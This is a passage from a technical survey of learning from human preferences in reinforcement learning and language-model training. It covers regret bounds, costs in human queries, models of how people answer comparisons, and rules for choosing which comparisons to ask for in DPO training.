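and its value is $\theta^\top\phi(\pi)$. This looks like a duelling bandit with features, but the list of arms is enormous. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, ways to assign an action to every state at every step.

The learner also can't compute $\phi(\pi)$ until it knows how actions change the state. A delivery robot that heads for a ramp might reach it 80% of the time and end up at the stairs otherwise. To evaluate this policy, the learner needs to know both the 80% and how strongly the person prefers the ramp to the stairs. The robot can measure the 80% through repeated trials, but learning the preference requires a person, so environment steps and human answers are counted separately.

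### Sampling a world and a reward

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their algorithm extends Self-Sparring, which draws both arms from one Thompson sampler. It keeps beliefs about where each action leads and about the reward for each action in each state. Every round has five steps:

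1. The algorithm draws one full set of transition probabilities and one full set of rewards from its beliefs.
2. It computes the best policy for that imaginary world by value iteration, a standard planning method that works backwards from the last step.
3. It repeats the first two steps with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. It runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory was better.
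5. It updates both sets of beliefs.

Updating the transition beliefs only takes counting. For the rewards, the algorithm records how often each trajectory takes each action in each state. Let $x_i$ be the second trajectory's counts minus the first's, and let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ if the person prefers the second and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

$$\hat r = \Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

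This is linear regression, with $\lambda$ keeping the estimates small while data are scarce. Actions that occur equally often in both trajectories cancel out.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the expected regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

with high probability. The proof compares the squared regret of each round with the information that the round provides about which policy is best. Novoseller and colleagues showed that this ratio eventually stays below a fixed limit, so a round with high regret must also be informative. Because there is only a finite amount to learn about which policy is best, the total regret is limited too.

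The guarantee assumes that utility adds up over the steps and that the probability of winning rises linearly with the utility difference, rather than logistically. It is also asymptotic, because the limit on the ratio applies only once the transition beliefs have converged. In the example with 10 states, a million steps contain 50,000 comparisons. The formula then gives a regret of about 40,000, but regret cannot exceed 50,000 even with the worst possible choices. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where it was competitive with a method that was given the numerical rewards.

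Novoseller and colleagues designed their algorithm for settings where running a trial takes as much effort as asking about it, so it asks for a preference after every pair of trajectories.

### The most uncertain pair of policies

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved a bound that holds after any number of rounds and allows logistic answers. Their features can describe a trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot ever visited its charger, so the best action may depend on what the robot has already done. When the learner knows the environment, each round applies Saha's rule for options with features to the average features of policies:

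1. The algorithm fits the weights $\hat\theta$ to all the answers so far by logistic regression, and adjusts them if they exceed a known limit on their size.
2. It keeps every policy that could still be the best.
3. From these, it picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
4. It runs each policy once, asks which trajectory was better, and adds the pair to the information matrix $V$.

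The new difficulty in the proof is that $V$ records the policies' average features, while the answers concern the particular trajectories that people saw. Pacchiano and colleagues showed that the matrix built from averages is very unlikely to differ much from the one built from those trajectories. The regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and it does not depend on the number of states.

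It does matter when the environment is unknown. The algorithm then estimates $\phi(\pi)$ from the transitions it has seen, and adds an allowance for each action in each state that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. With $H$ steps per trajectory, the regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The allowance also enters the third step, so the algorithm may pick two policies mainly because they lead to unfamiliar states. A person still has to judge the result, even though the robot could have explored those states alone.

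Fitting the weights is easy, but nobody knows how to carry out the second and third steps efficiently. The second step compares every policy with every other, and even the small example has $10^{70}$ policies. The third cannot use value iteration, which relies on the total reward being a sum over steps. The uncertainty of a pair is not such a sum, because it depends on the average features of whole trajectories. Wu and Sun (2023) make both objections in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, and the objections apply even when the states and actions would fit in a small table.

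### Turning answers into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argued that existing reward-based algorithms can handle most of the task of learning from preferences. Between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person giving preferences, they put an interface that stores one reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that could still be correct. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether those functions roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than the reference.

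If they agree, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone. If not, it requests the same comparison many times and uses the link function to turn the win rate into a difference in reward. It then discards the reward functions that fit this result badly.

Wang and colleagues proved that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from preference queries with no more interaction with the environment than it would need with real rewards. The algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, as most do. The number of queries it needs answered depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards have to be, but does not grow with the number of trajectories the algorithm tries.

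"Little harder" therefore describes the number of environment steps, and learning can still require a great many human answers. One of their examples compares single actions instead of whole trajectories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one then takes $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ answers. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 50,000 episodes but about 6.5 million answers. If five known features determined the reward, about 65,000 answers would be enough. The answers to a repeated question must also be independent, which is doubtful if they all come from one person.

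The reduction requires the learner to know the link function, whose slope must never be close to zero. Wang and colleagues proved that without these conditions the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose one policy always gives a middling outcome and another gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. If the best, middling and worst outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the safe policy is better, but if the middling outcome's utility is 0.4, the risky one is. A person who never makes mistakes would give the same answers in both cases. Perfectly consistent answers are enough to find the best arm in a duelling bandit, but when policies have random outcomes, the learner also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are, which it learns from how inconsistent the answers are.

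Wang and colleagues looked for the von Neumann winner when preferences are cyclic. If people judge only the final state, two copies of a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for changing rewards can play each other, with a reward of one for a win. This method applies Sparring with policies as the arms, and it is efficient when the states and actions fit in a table.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

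Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) completely separated collecting trajectories from asking for human feedback in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, REGIME, first explores until it can predict what any policy would do. It then selects pairs of policies one at a time, choosing the pair whose difference in features is least covered by the earlier pairs, and runs the selected policies. People compare the resulting trajectories in one batch after all of them have been collected. Finally, the algorithm fits a reward to these comparisons and plans with it.

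To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, leaving out factors such as the number of steps, REGIME needs about

$$\frac{S^2Ad + d^2/\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ pairs of trajectories} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2} \text{ human answers}$$

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features, total rewards that differ by at most 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on exploration is 10 billion episodes and the bound on human feedback is about 260,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of states would quadruple the exploration and leave the number of comparisons unchanged. Zhan and colleagues calculate that the algorithm in *Dueling RL* needs the larger number of both episodes and comparisons.

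This result shows most clearly that people's answers are needed to learn the reward. The number of answers needed depends on the reward's complexity, regardless of the environment's size. The result depends on having a short list of features. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) proves a lower bound for one-step decisions that depends instead on the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many situations the available policies can treat independently.

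REGIME chooses all its queries before it receives any answers, so it has to cover every feature difference, including those that do not affect the best policy. The same trajectories can then be used to learn many people's rewards, but a person with one simple task may answer questions that are irrelevant to it. Selecting the pairs also still requires the search over policies that nobody can carry out efficiently.

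### Random rewards instead of a search

Wu and Sun replaced that search with random noise, which their algorithm adds to its estimated rewards and values. It then uses ordinary planning to find the best policy under these noisy estimates. The noise is largest where the estimates are most uncertain, so some rounds favour policies the algorithm would otherwise neglect. The algorithm compares each new policy with the previous round's, because two trajectories from the same policy look more and more alike as learning proceeds. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) also finds that pairing new and older policies balances exploration and exploitation.

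This was the first algorithm for the problem with both a worst-case regret bound that grows more slowly than $T$ and a polynomial running time. But the bound includes a term of order $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$, which is $10^{14}$ for ten features and ten steps, while the regret over a million rounds cannot exceed 20 million.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the approach more practical by letting any reinforcement learning program do the planning. Each round, their algorithm draws one set of reward weights and trains a policy for it. If the draws centre on the current estimate, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3T/\kappa}$. If they centre on zero, the algorithm ignores which policies look good, so it may run very poor ones, but it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $d^3/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$ rounds.

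A second version waits to ask about the pairs it collects until they would add a set amount of information. It then uses D-optimal design to select the most informative pairs, which people can judge in parallel. On a simulated pole-balancing task with artificial answers, this version performed best and needed far fewer answers than asking about every pair. All versions did about as well as training on the true reward. The main drawback is computing time, because the algorithm trains a new policy for every draw.

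Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, dropped the assumption that a short list of features determines rewards and transitions, and required only that both be smooth, as in Bayesian optimisation. Their algorithm, PROSTO, runs in polynomial time, and its average regret per comparison shrinks to zero, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With five state and action variables and a commonly used level of smoothness (a Matérn kernel with parameter 2.5), halving the average regret at that rate takes about 4,000 times as many human comparisons.

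### How many answers are unavoidable?

Wu and Sun's algorithm also decides whether to ask at all. It draws pairs of reward functions from its beliefs and checks how much they disagree, on average, about the two trajectories. If the disagreement is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, it does not ask. Skipping such questions adds up to about $\varepsilon$ of regret per round, while settling the larger disagreements takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Over a million rounds, leaving out all other factors:

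| Threshold | Regret | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many answers. Sekhari and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case for duelling bandits with contexts. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ then requires a number of answers proportional to $T$. On easier problems, a good selection rule can need fewer answers, as in the pole-balancing test.

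The scale of the rewards can matter even more. A difference of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over 100 steps, which can make the answer to a query almost certain and therefore uninformative. The table uses the formulas above for ten features, with $\varepsilon$ set to a tenth of the largest difference in total reward.

| Largest difference | $1/\kappa$ | Answers, REGIME | Answers, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues |
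|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 | 510,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million | 600,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 49 billion | 22 million |

Zhan and colleagues suggested asking people to compare two actions in the same state instead of two trajectories. The relevant difference is then the most reward that one wrong action can lose, which is usually small because a good policy can recover from it. But the person has to judge each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, the first algorithm for online training of language models whose bound does not grow exponentially with the reward scale. Earlier researchers had conjectured that such growth might be unavoidable.

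All these figures are far above the 700 or so comparisons that Christiano's group needed for simulated robots. The bounds cover the least favourable reward function and leave out constants, so they are no use for planning how many labels to collect. They are more useful for understanding how the number of answers needed grows with the number of features, the accuracy required and the range of total rewards, but not with the number of states.

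According to Liu and colleagues, many methods for language models treat each prompt as a separate problem and the whole response as a single action. The learner then has no transitions to explore, so only this theory's bounds on the number of human answers still apply.

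## What if people's answers do not fit the model?

Most methods that learn a reward or utility function assume that people's preferences are stable, so how they are asked does not change what they prefer. These methods also assume that people's mistakes are independent, so the mistakes cancel out over many answers, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in utility between the two options. A standard Bradley–Terry fit needs all three assumptions, but some duelling bandit algorithms can work without them, for example when preferences form a cycle. Experiments have cast doubt on each assumption.

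### Choosing one bet and valuing the other

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a game in a Las Vegas casino that 44 people played with their own money. Each pair of bets contained a safe bet and a long shot with the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The long shot had 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Players first chose which bet in each pair to play. Later they saw each bet on its own and named a price for selling it, under rules that made an honest price the best strategy.

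If a stable utility determined both answers, the bet that a player chose would also get the higher price. The results were:

| | Safe bet priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the long shot | 25 | 230 |

When players had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time. The opposite reversal happened only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that this happens because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point. If so, people should also undervalue bets with a large possible loss, and they did. This counts against the idea that players named high prices just to keep playing.

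Random mistakes would produce the figures in the table only if players priced the bets almost perfectly but chose wrongly about 43% of the time. An earlier study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), suggests that people were not guessing when they chose. In one experiment, 173 students rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Students who chose the safe bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed their preference and 3.06 when they did not. In another, 14 students answered every question three times for real money and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third round. They still reversed their preference in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet. Repeating a question cancels out independent mistakes, but not a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction.

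Gray explains in *Preference Reversal* that Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced the problem to a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that people's preferences should not depend on how they are asked. On this view, people partly construct their preferences while answering, so there may be no single utility function for a learner to discover.

One response is to ask questions that resemble the final decision. A learner that requests only comparisons and uses them to predict choices avoids the conflict between choosing and pricing, which remains in a system that combines comparisons with prices or ratings.

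Another reply is to change the response model. The standard gamble assumes that people take probabilities at face value, but according to prospect theory, they do not. If a patient who is indifferent at a 90% chance of a cure treats 90% as if it were 71%, the utility of living with the condition is 0.71, not 0.9, even though the patient made no mistake. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, showed that standard elicitation can fail for such people and developed the Gamble Equivalence Method, which allows for distorted probabilities and still reduces the worst-case loss efficiently. The tests used simulated users. The method corrects one known distortion but still assumes that people have stable underlying values.

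### Questions that are hard to answer

Even someone with stable preferences finds some comparisons hard. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Erdem Bıyık and colleagues, describes a robot learning how fast to move when it fetches plates. The person's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A robot that uses volume removal might ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, because the answer should show whether the ideal is above or below 5, but the person can hardly see the difference between the two speeds.

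Comparing 1 with 9 would divide the possibilities at the same point and be much easier. Suppose utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the ideal, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model:

| Speeds compared | Chance that the person picks the better one | Share of possibilities removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 85% | 50% | 0.42 bits |
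| 1 and 9 | 93% | 50% | 0.76 bits |

Volume removal scores all three pairs equally, and so does any rule that selects pairs only by how unpredictable their answers are. As the learner works out the obvious preferences, more of the remaining unpredictable pairs are close ones that people also find hard to compare.

Bıyık and colleagues instead used information gain, in the form that Houlsby and colleagues had given it, and interpreted its second term as the difficulty of the question for the person. For a query $Q$ with answer $q$ and reward weights $w$,

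$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = \underbrace{H(q \mid Q)}_{\text{learner's uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(q \mid Q, w)\bigr]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

A query scores well if the learner cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method chose them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to find the options indistinguishable, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Volume removal is unusually prone to hard questions, though, and with simulated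 users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries.

Information gain also gives a simple rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, the learner should stop as soon as no single question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Information gain has diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. The same rule can fail for the expected value of information, because two questions may be useful only together, as in Boutilier's example with six outcomes in a circle.

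People can also be allowed to answer "about equal". The model in *Asking Easy Questions* adds a threshold $\delta$ for noticing a difference:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + R_b - R_a}}, \qquad P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(a)\,P(b)$$

With $\delta = 1$, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. Allowing this answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations. A tie also indicates that the rewards are probably close, information that would be lost in a forced choice.

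### Judging the decisions in a trajectory

The usual model also assumes that when people compare trajectories, the utility of each clip is the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip a lower total reward, but most people would probably prefer it.

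Their alternative is that people judge how good the decisions were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest after taking action $a$ there. The shortfall of a clip is

$$D(\tau) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr], \qquad P(\tau_a \text{ beats } \tau_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(D(\tau_b)-D(\tau_a))}}$$

Knox and colleagues call $D$ "regret", but it measures the behaviour in a clip, whereas a bandit learner's regret measures the learner's own choices. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A clip with two steps towards the goal and one with two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 answer. Their values of $D$ are 0 and 4, so the new model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. If people answer as the new model predicts, a learner that uses the summed-reward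 model might never select this question, because under that model the answer would be random.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more. The average prediction error, measured as log loss, was 0.57 for the decision-quality model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The decision-quality model was modestly better than summed reward, giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57% instead of 54%.

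With about 18 to 90 answers, the decision-quality model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, though both always did with 180 or more. But the summed-reward model did worse than a random policy without extra pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help it. The decision-quality model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

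### What the wrong model learns

Suppose people judge decisions but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learned "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other.

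An exact advantage function does no harm as a reward. No policy can collect more than zero in total, and the policies that collect exactly zero are the same ones that are optimal for the true reward. Learning can even be faster, because each step's reward immediately shows whether the action was good.

Estimation errors are more dangerous. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the level of the rewards, so the best actions may all score slightly above zero or all slightly below it. If every step around a loop scores +0.1, a robot that circles for 1,000 steps collects 100 and has no reason to finish its task. If every step scores −0.1, the robot has a reason to end the task early, even by a poor route. Knox and colleagues compared two methods in 1,080 simulated runs. One used the learned function as a reward, and the other took the action that the function scored highest.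 The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

A partial remedy for the bias is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a known reward of zero for each further step. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to zero.

### Helping people to answer

A designer can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with models based on summed reward and on decision quality. Showing people the relevant number for each clip brought their answers closer to the intended model. So did training them to work out that number themselves, which is more practical because the designer does not need to know the true reward while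 collecting answers. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases.

Training did not always carry over to a new task. People trained to add up rewards kept doing so in a different game, but people trained to judge decisions did not carry their method over, possibly because the longer calculation had tired them. Training people to add up rewards also made their answers better fit the model that assumes they do so, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor policies.

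These experiments are further evidence that answers depend on how people are asked. The researchers taught everyone the true reward, so they could check whether an intervention helped people express it. With personal tastes, a designer could not easily tell whether training had clarified a preference or changed it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that people cannot attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget about its distance from other people. A robot that treats all parts of the demonstration as equally reliable then has to use its first queries to correct what it learned from the neglected parts.

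Their method sorts the features of the task into three groups and sets the robot's initial beliefs accordingly. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they showed about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Information gain then favours queries about the poorly taught features, since these are the most uncertain. Before each query, the robot can also explain which features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. The response model gives each feature $l$ an attention level $\beta_l$:

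$$P(\tau_a \text{ beats } \tau_b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(\tau_a)-\phi_l(\tau_b)]\bigr)}$$

If the person follows the explanation, $\beta_l$ is zero for every other feature.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, behaviour based on the corrected beliefs scored on average 13.0% higher than behaviour from standard active learning after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The standard method also started from the demonstrations and used information gain. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

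Explanations were less consistently useful in simulation. When only one feature was poorly taught, they helped at first but later reduced performance, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward after ten queries, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier, though people did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature. The study supplied the correct list of poorly taught features, so it did not test what happens when the robot misidentifies them.

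### Wrong answers and unequal annotators

Some answers are wrong for reasons unrelated to the options, such as a slip of the finger. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers are reversed at random, a win probability of $p$ becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If each answer is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, every gap is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the better option still wins more often as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The number of duels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a learner needs about 2.8 times as many duels when 20% of answers are reversed, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

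Random reversals do more damage to the estimated sizes of utility differences. If 5% of answers are reversed and the learner ignores this, it estimates a true difference of 1 as 0.9, but a true difference of 5 as only 2.8. These errors can change which policy the learner rates best when it has to add up rewards or average over uncertain outcomes.

Including $\varepsilon$ in the response model corrects the estimates if its value is about right. It also limits the influence of any one answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, a single answer can change the odds between two candidate reward functions by a factor of at most 19. Without it, an answer that contradicts a utility difference of 5 can change the odds by a factor of 148. Deliberately false answers are harder to handle because people can give them in the duels that matter most. Saha and Gaillard's regret bound allows for this case.

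Annotators also differ in how consistently they answer. A common way to model this is to multiply the reward difference by a factor $\beta$ for each person. For a difference of 1, someone with $\beta = 2$ picks the better option 88% of the time, while someone with $\beta = 0.2$ does so 55% of the time. One answer from the first person carries about as much Fisher information as 42 from the second. An appendix to *Asking Easy Questions* shows how to learn $\beta$ and the threshold $\delta$ together with the reward, by averaging the information gain over their possible values.

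A learner cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards using one person's comparisons alone. With several people, it can estimate their relative consistency, but only by assuming that they all want the same thing. Liu and colleagues point out that human feedback is noisy and subjective, and that it varies between annotators. Someone who often disagrees with the others may be careless or have different values, and a model with one shared reward treats the disagreement as noise in either case.

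## Do chosen comparisons beat random ones when training language models?

Preference training for a language model is a duelling bandit with contexts. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and an annotator's choice between two responses is a duel. Nash learning treats responses as arms in the same way. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, added a freedom that a search engine lacks, which is to choose the prompts as well. They ignored the regret of showing annotators poor responses and measured only how far the final policy $\pi$ falls short on its worst prompt:

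$$\max_x \Bigl[\max_y r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Bigr]$$

This suits a company that pays people to compare responses, since comparing bad responses takes no more of their time than comparing good ones. The company wants the best model it can get from a given number of comparisons. The baseline is to pick pairs of responses at random.

### Direct preference optimisation

Most of the experiments train with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The older method fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. DPO does without both steps. It starts from the exact solution to the penalised problem, in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

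$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward function. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The remaining term is the implicit reward $\hat r$. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the annotators' answers as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

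$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. Their implicit rewards differ by $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$, so the model predicts that the first wins 53% of the time.

Each answer pushes the model towards the preferred response, and the push is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer. If annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$ and the model predicts this with probability $q$, the average push towards the first response is proportional to

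$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and $q$ is one half. The average push is then $p - \tfrac12$, the gap of the duel. If annotators are evenly split over a pair, their answers push the model in opposite directions and cancel out.

### Four early rules

Mehta and colleagues looked for prompts on which the best response was most uncertain. For each prompt, their algorithm computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the highest Borda score among the responses. It picks the prompt where these two estimates differ most, then compares the response with the highest optimistic score to a random one. When utilities are a weighted sum of $d$ features, the shortfall on the worst prompt after $T$ comparisons is of order $d \log T/\sqrt T$.

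The practical version estimates uncertainty with dropout and draws the opponent from the model as it was before preference training, because a random string of words would be useless to compare with a language model's response. In a later revision of the paper, Mehta and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B on four datasets, with AI judges deciding the comparisons. Chosen pairs produced better models than random pairs, especially late in training, and by more than 13% in the best cases. But the team could run only a few repeats and describes the results as somewhat noisy.

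Other rules for choosing comparisons followed in 2024. Das and colleagues, whose work Zhao and Jun describe, requested comparisons for the pairs with the widest confidence intervals. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used Double Thompson Sampling, which picks responses according to their probability of being the best. The random draws came from an epistemic neural network, which is designed to represent uncertainty about its own predictions. This method needed far fewer queries than passive exploration to perform well.

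*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents a selection method designed for DPO. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable (those with the highest entropy). It then generates two responses to each and keeps the pairs whose implicit rewards differ most. This aims to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, because those produce the largest updates. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, with GPT-4 as annotator, the method raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

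The argument for choosing pairs with wide implicit reward gaps depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model gives each response an equal chance of being preferred, the push is 0.5 whatever the answer. If it gives one response an 88% chance, the push is 0.88 when the model is wrong and 0.12 when it is right, so the average exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues expected this to happen mainly early in training. But before the first update all implicit rewards are zero, so the rule cannot rank any pairs.

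Later papers define the rule inconsistently. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline under Muldrew's name that selects the pairs with the lowest certainty, whereas Muldrew's rule selects those with the highest. A result for "preference certainty" can therefore refer to selecting either pairs with wide gaps or near-ties.

### Thirty models and nine rules

The early studies used different models, tasks and measures of success, so their results could not show which rule was best. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine rules on the same prompts. Their system works through about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64:

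1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty about it.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
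5. The ensemble learns from the new answers before the next batch.

Five of the rules use the ensemble's estimates. One of these, MaxMinLCB, comes from work by Pásztor and colleagues in 2024. Let $\underline p(j \succ k)$ be the lowest plausible probability that response $j$ beats response $k$. The rule picks

$$j_1 = \arg\max_j \min_{k \ne j} \underline p(j \succ k), \qquad j_2 = \arg\min_{k \ne j_1} \underline p(j_1 \succ k)$$

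The first response has the best worst case against any opponent, and the second is the opponent most likely to beat it. Melikidze and colleagues designed two of the other rules, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB, to find pairs that differ greatly in quality.

Suppose the plausible rewards of four responses are 2.7 to 3.3 for A, 2.4 to 3.2 for B, −1.5 to 1.5 for C, and −2.5 to 0.5 for D. The five rules would select these pairs:

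| Rule | How it selects a pair | Selected pair |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Widest confidence interval for the chance of winning | C and D |
| Double Thompson Sampling | The best responses in two random draws | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest response and its most dangerous opponent | A and B |
| DRTS | The best response in one random draw and the worst in another | A or B, with C or D |
| DeltaUCB | Highest optimistic chance that one beats the other | A and D |

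Saha's original InfoMax would have excluded C and D, since neither can be the best response. The version in this test leaves out that filter.

The other four rules don't use the estimates. One picks two responses at random. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule, named after an earlier dataset, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and needs no annotator because it treats the larger model's response as better.

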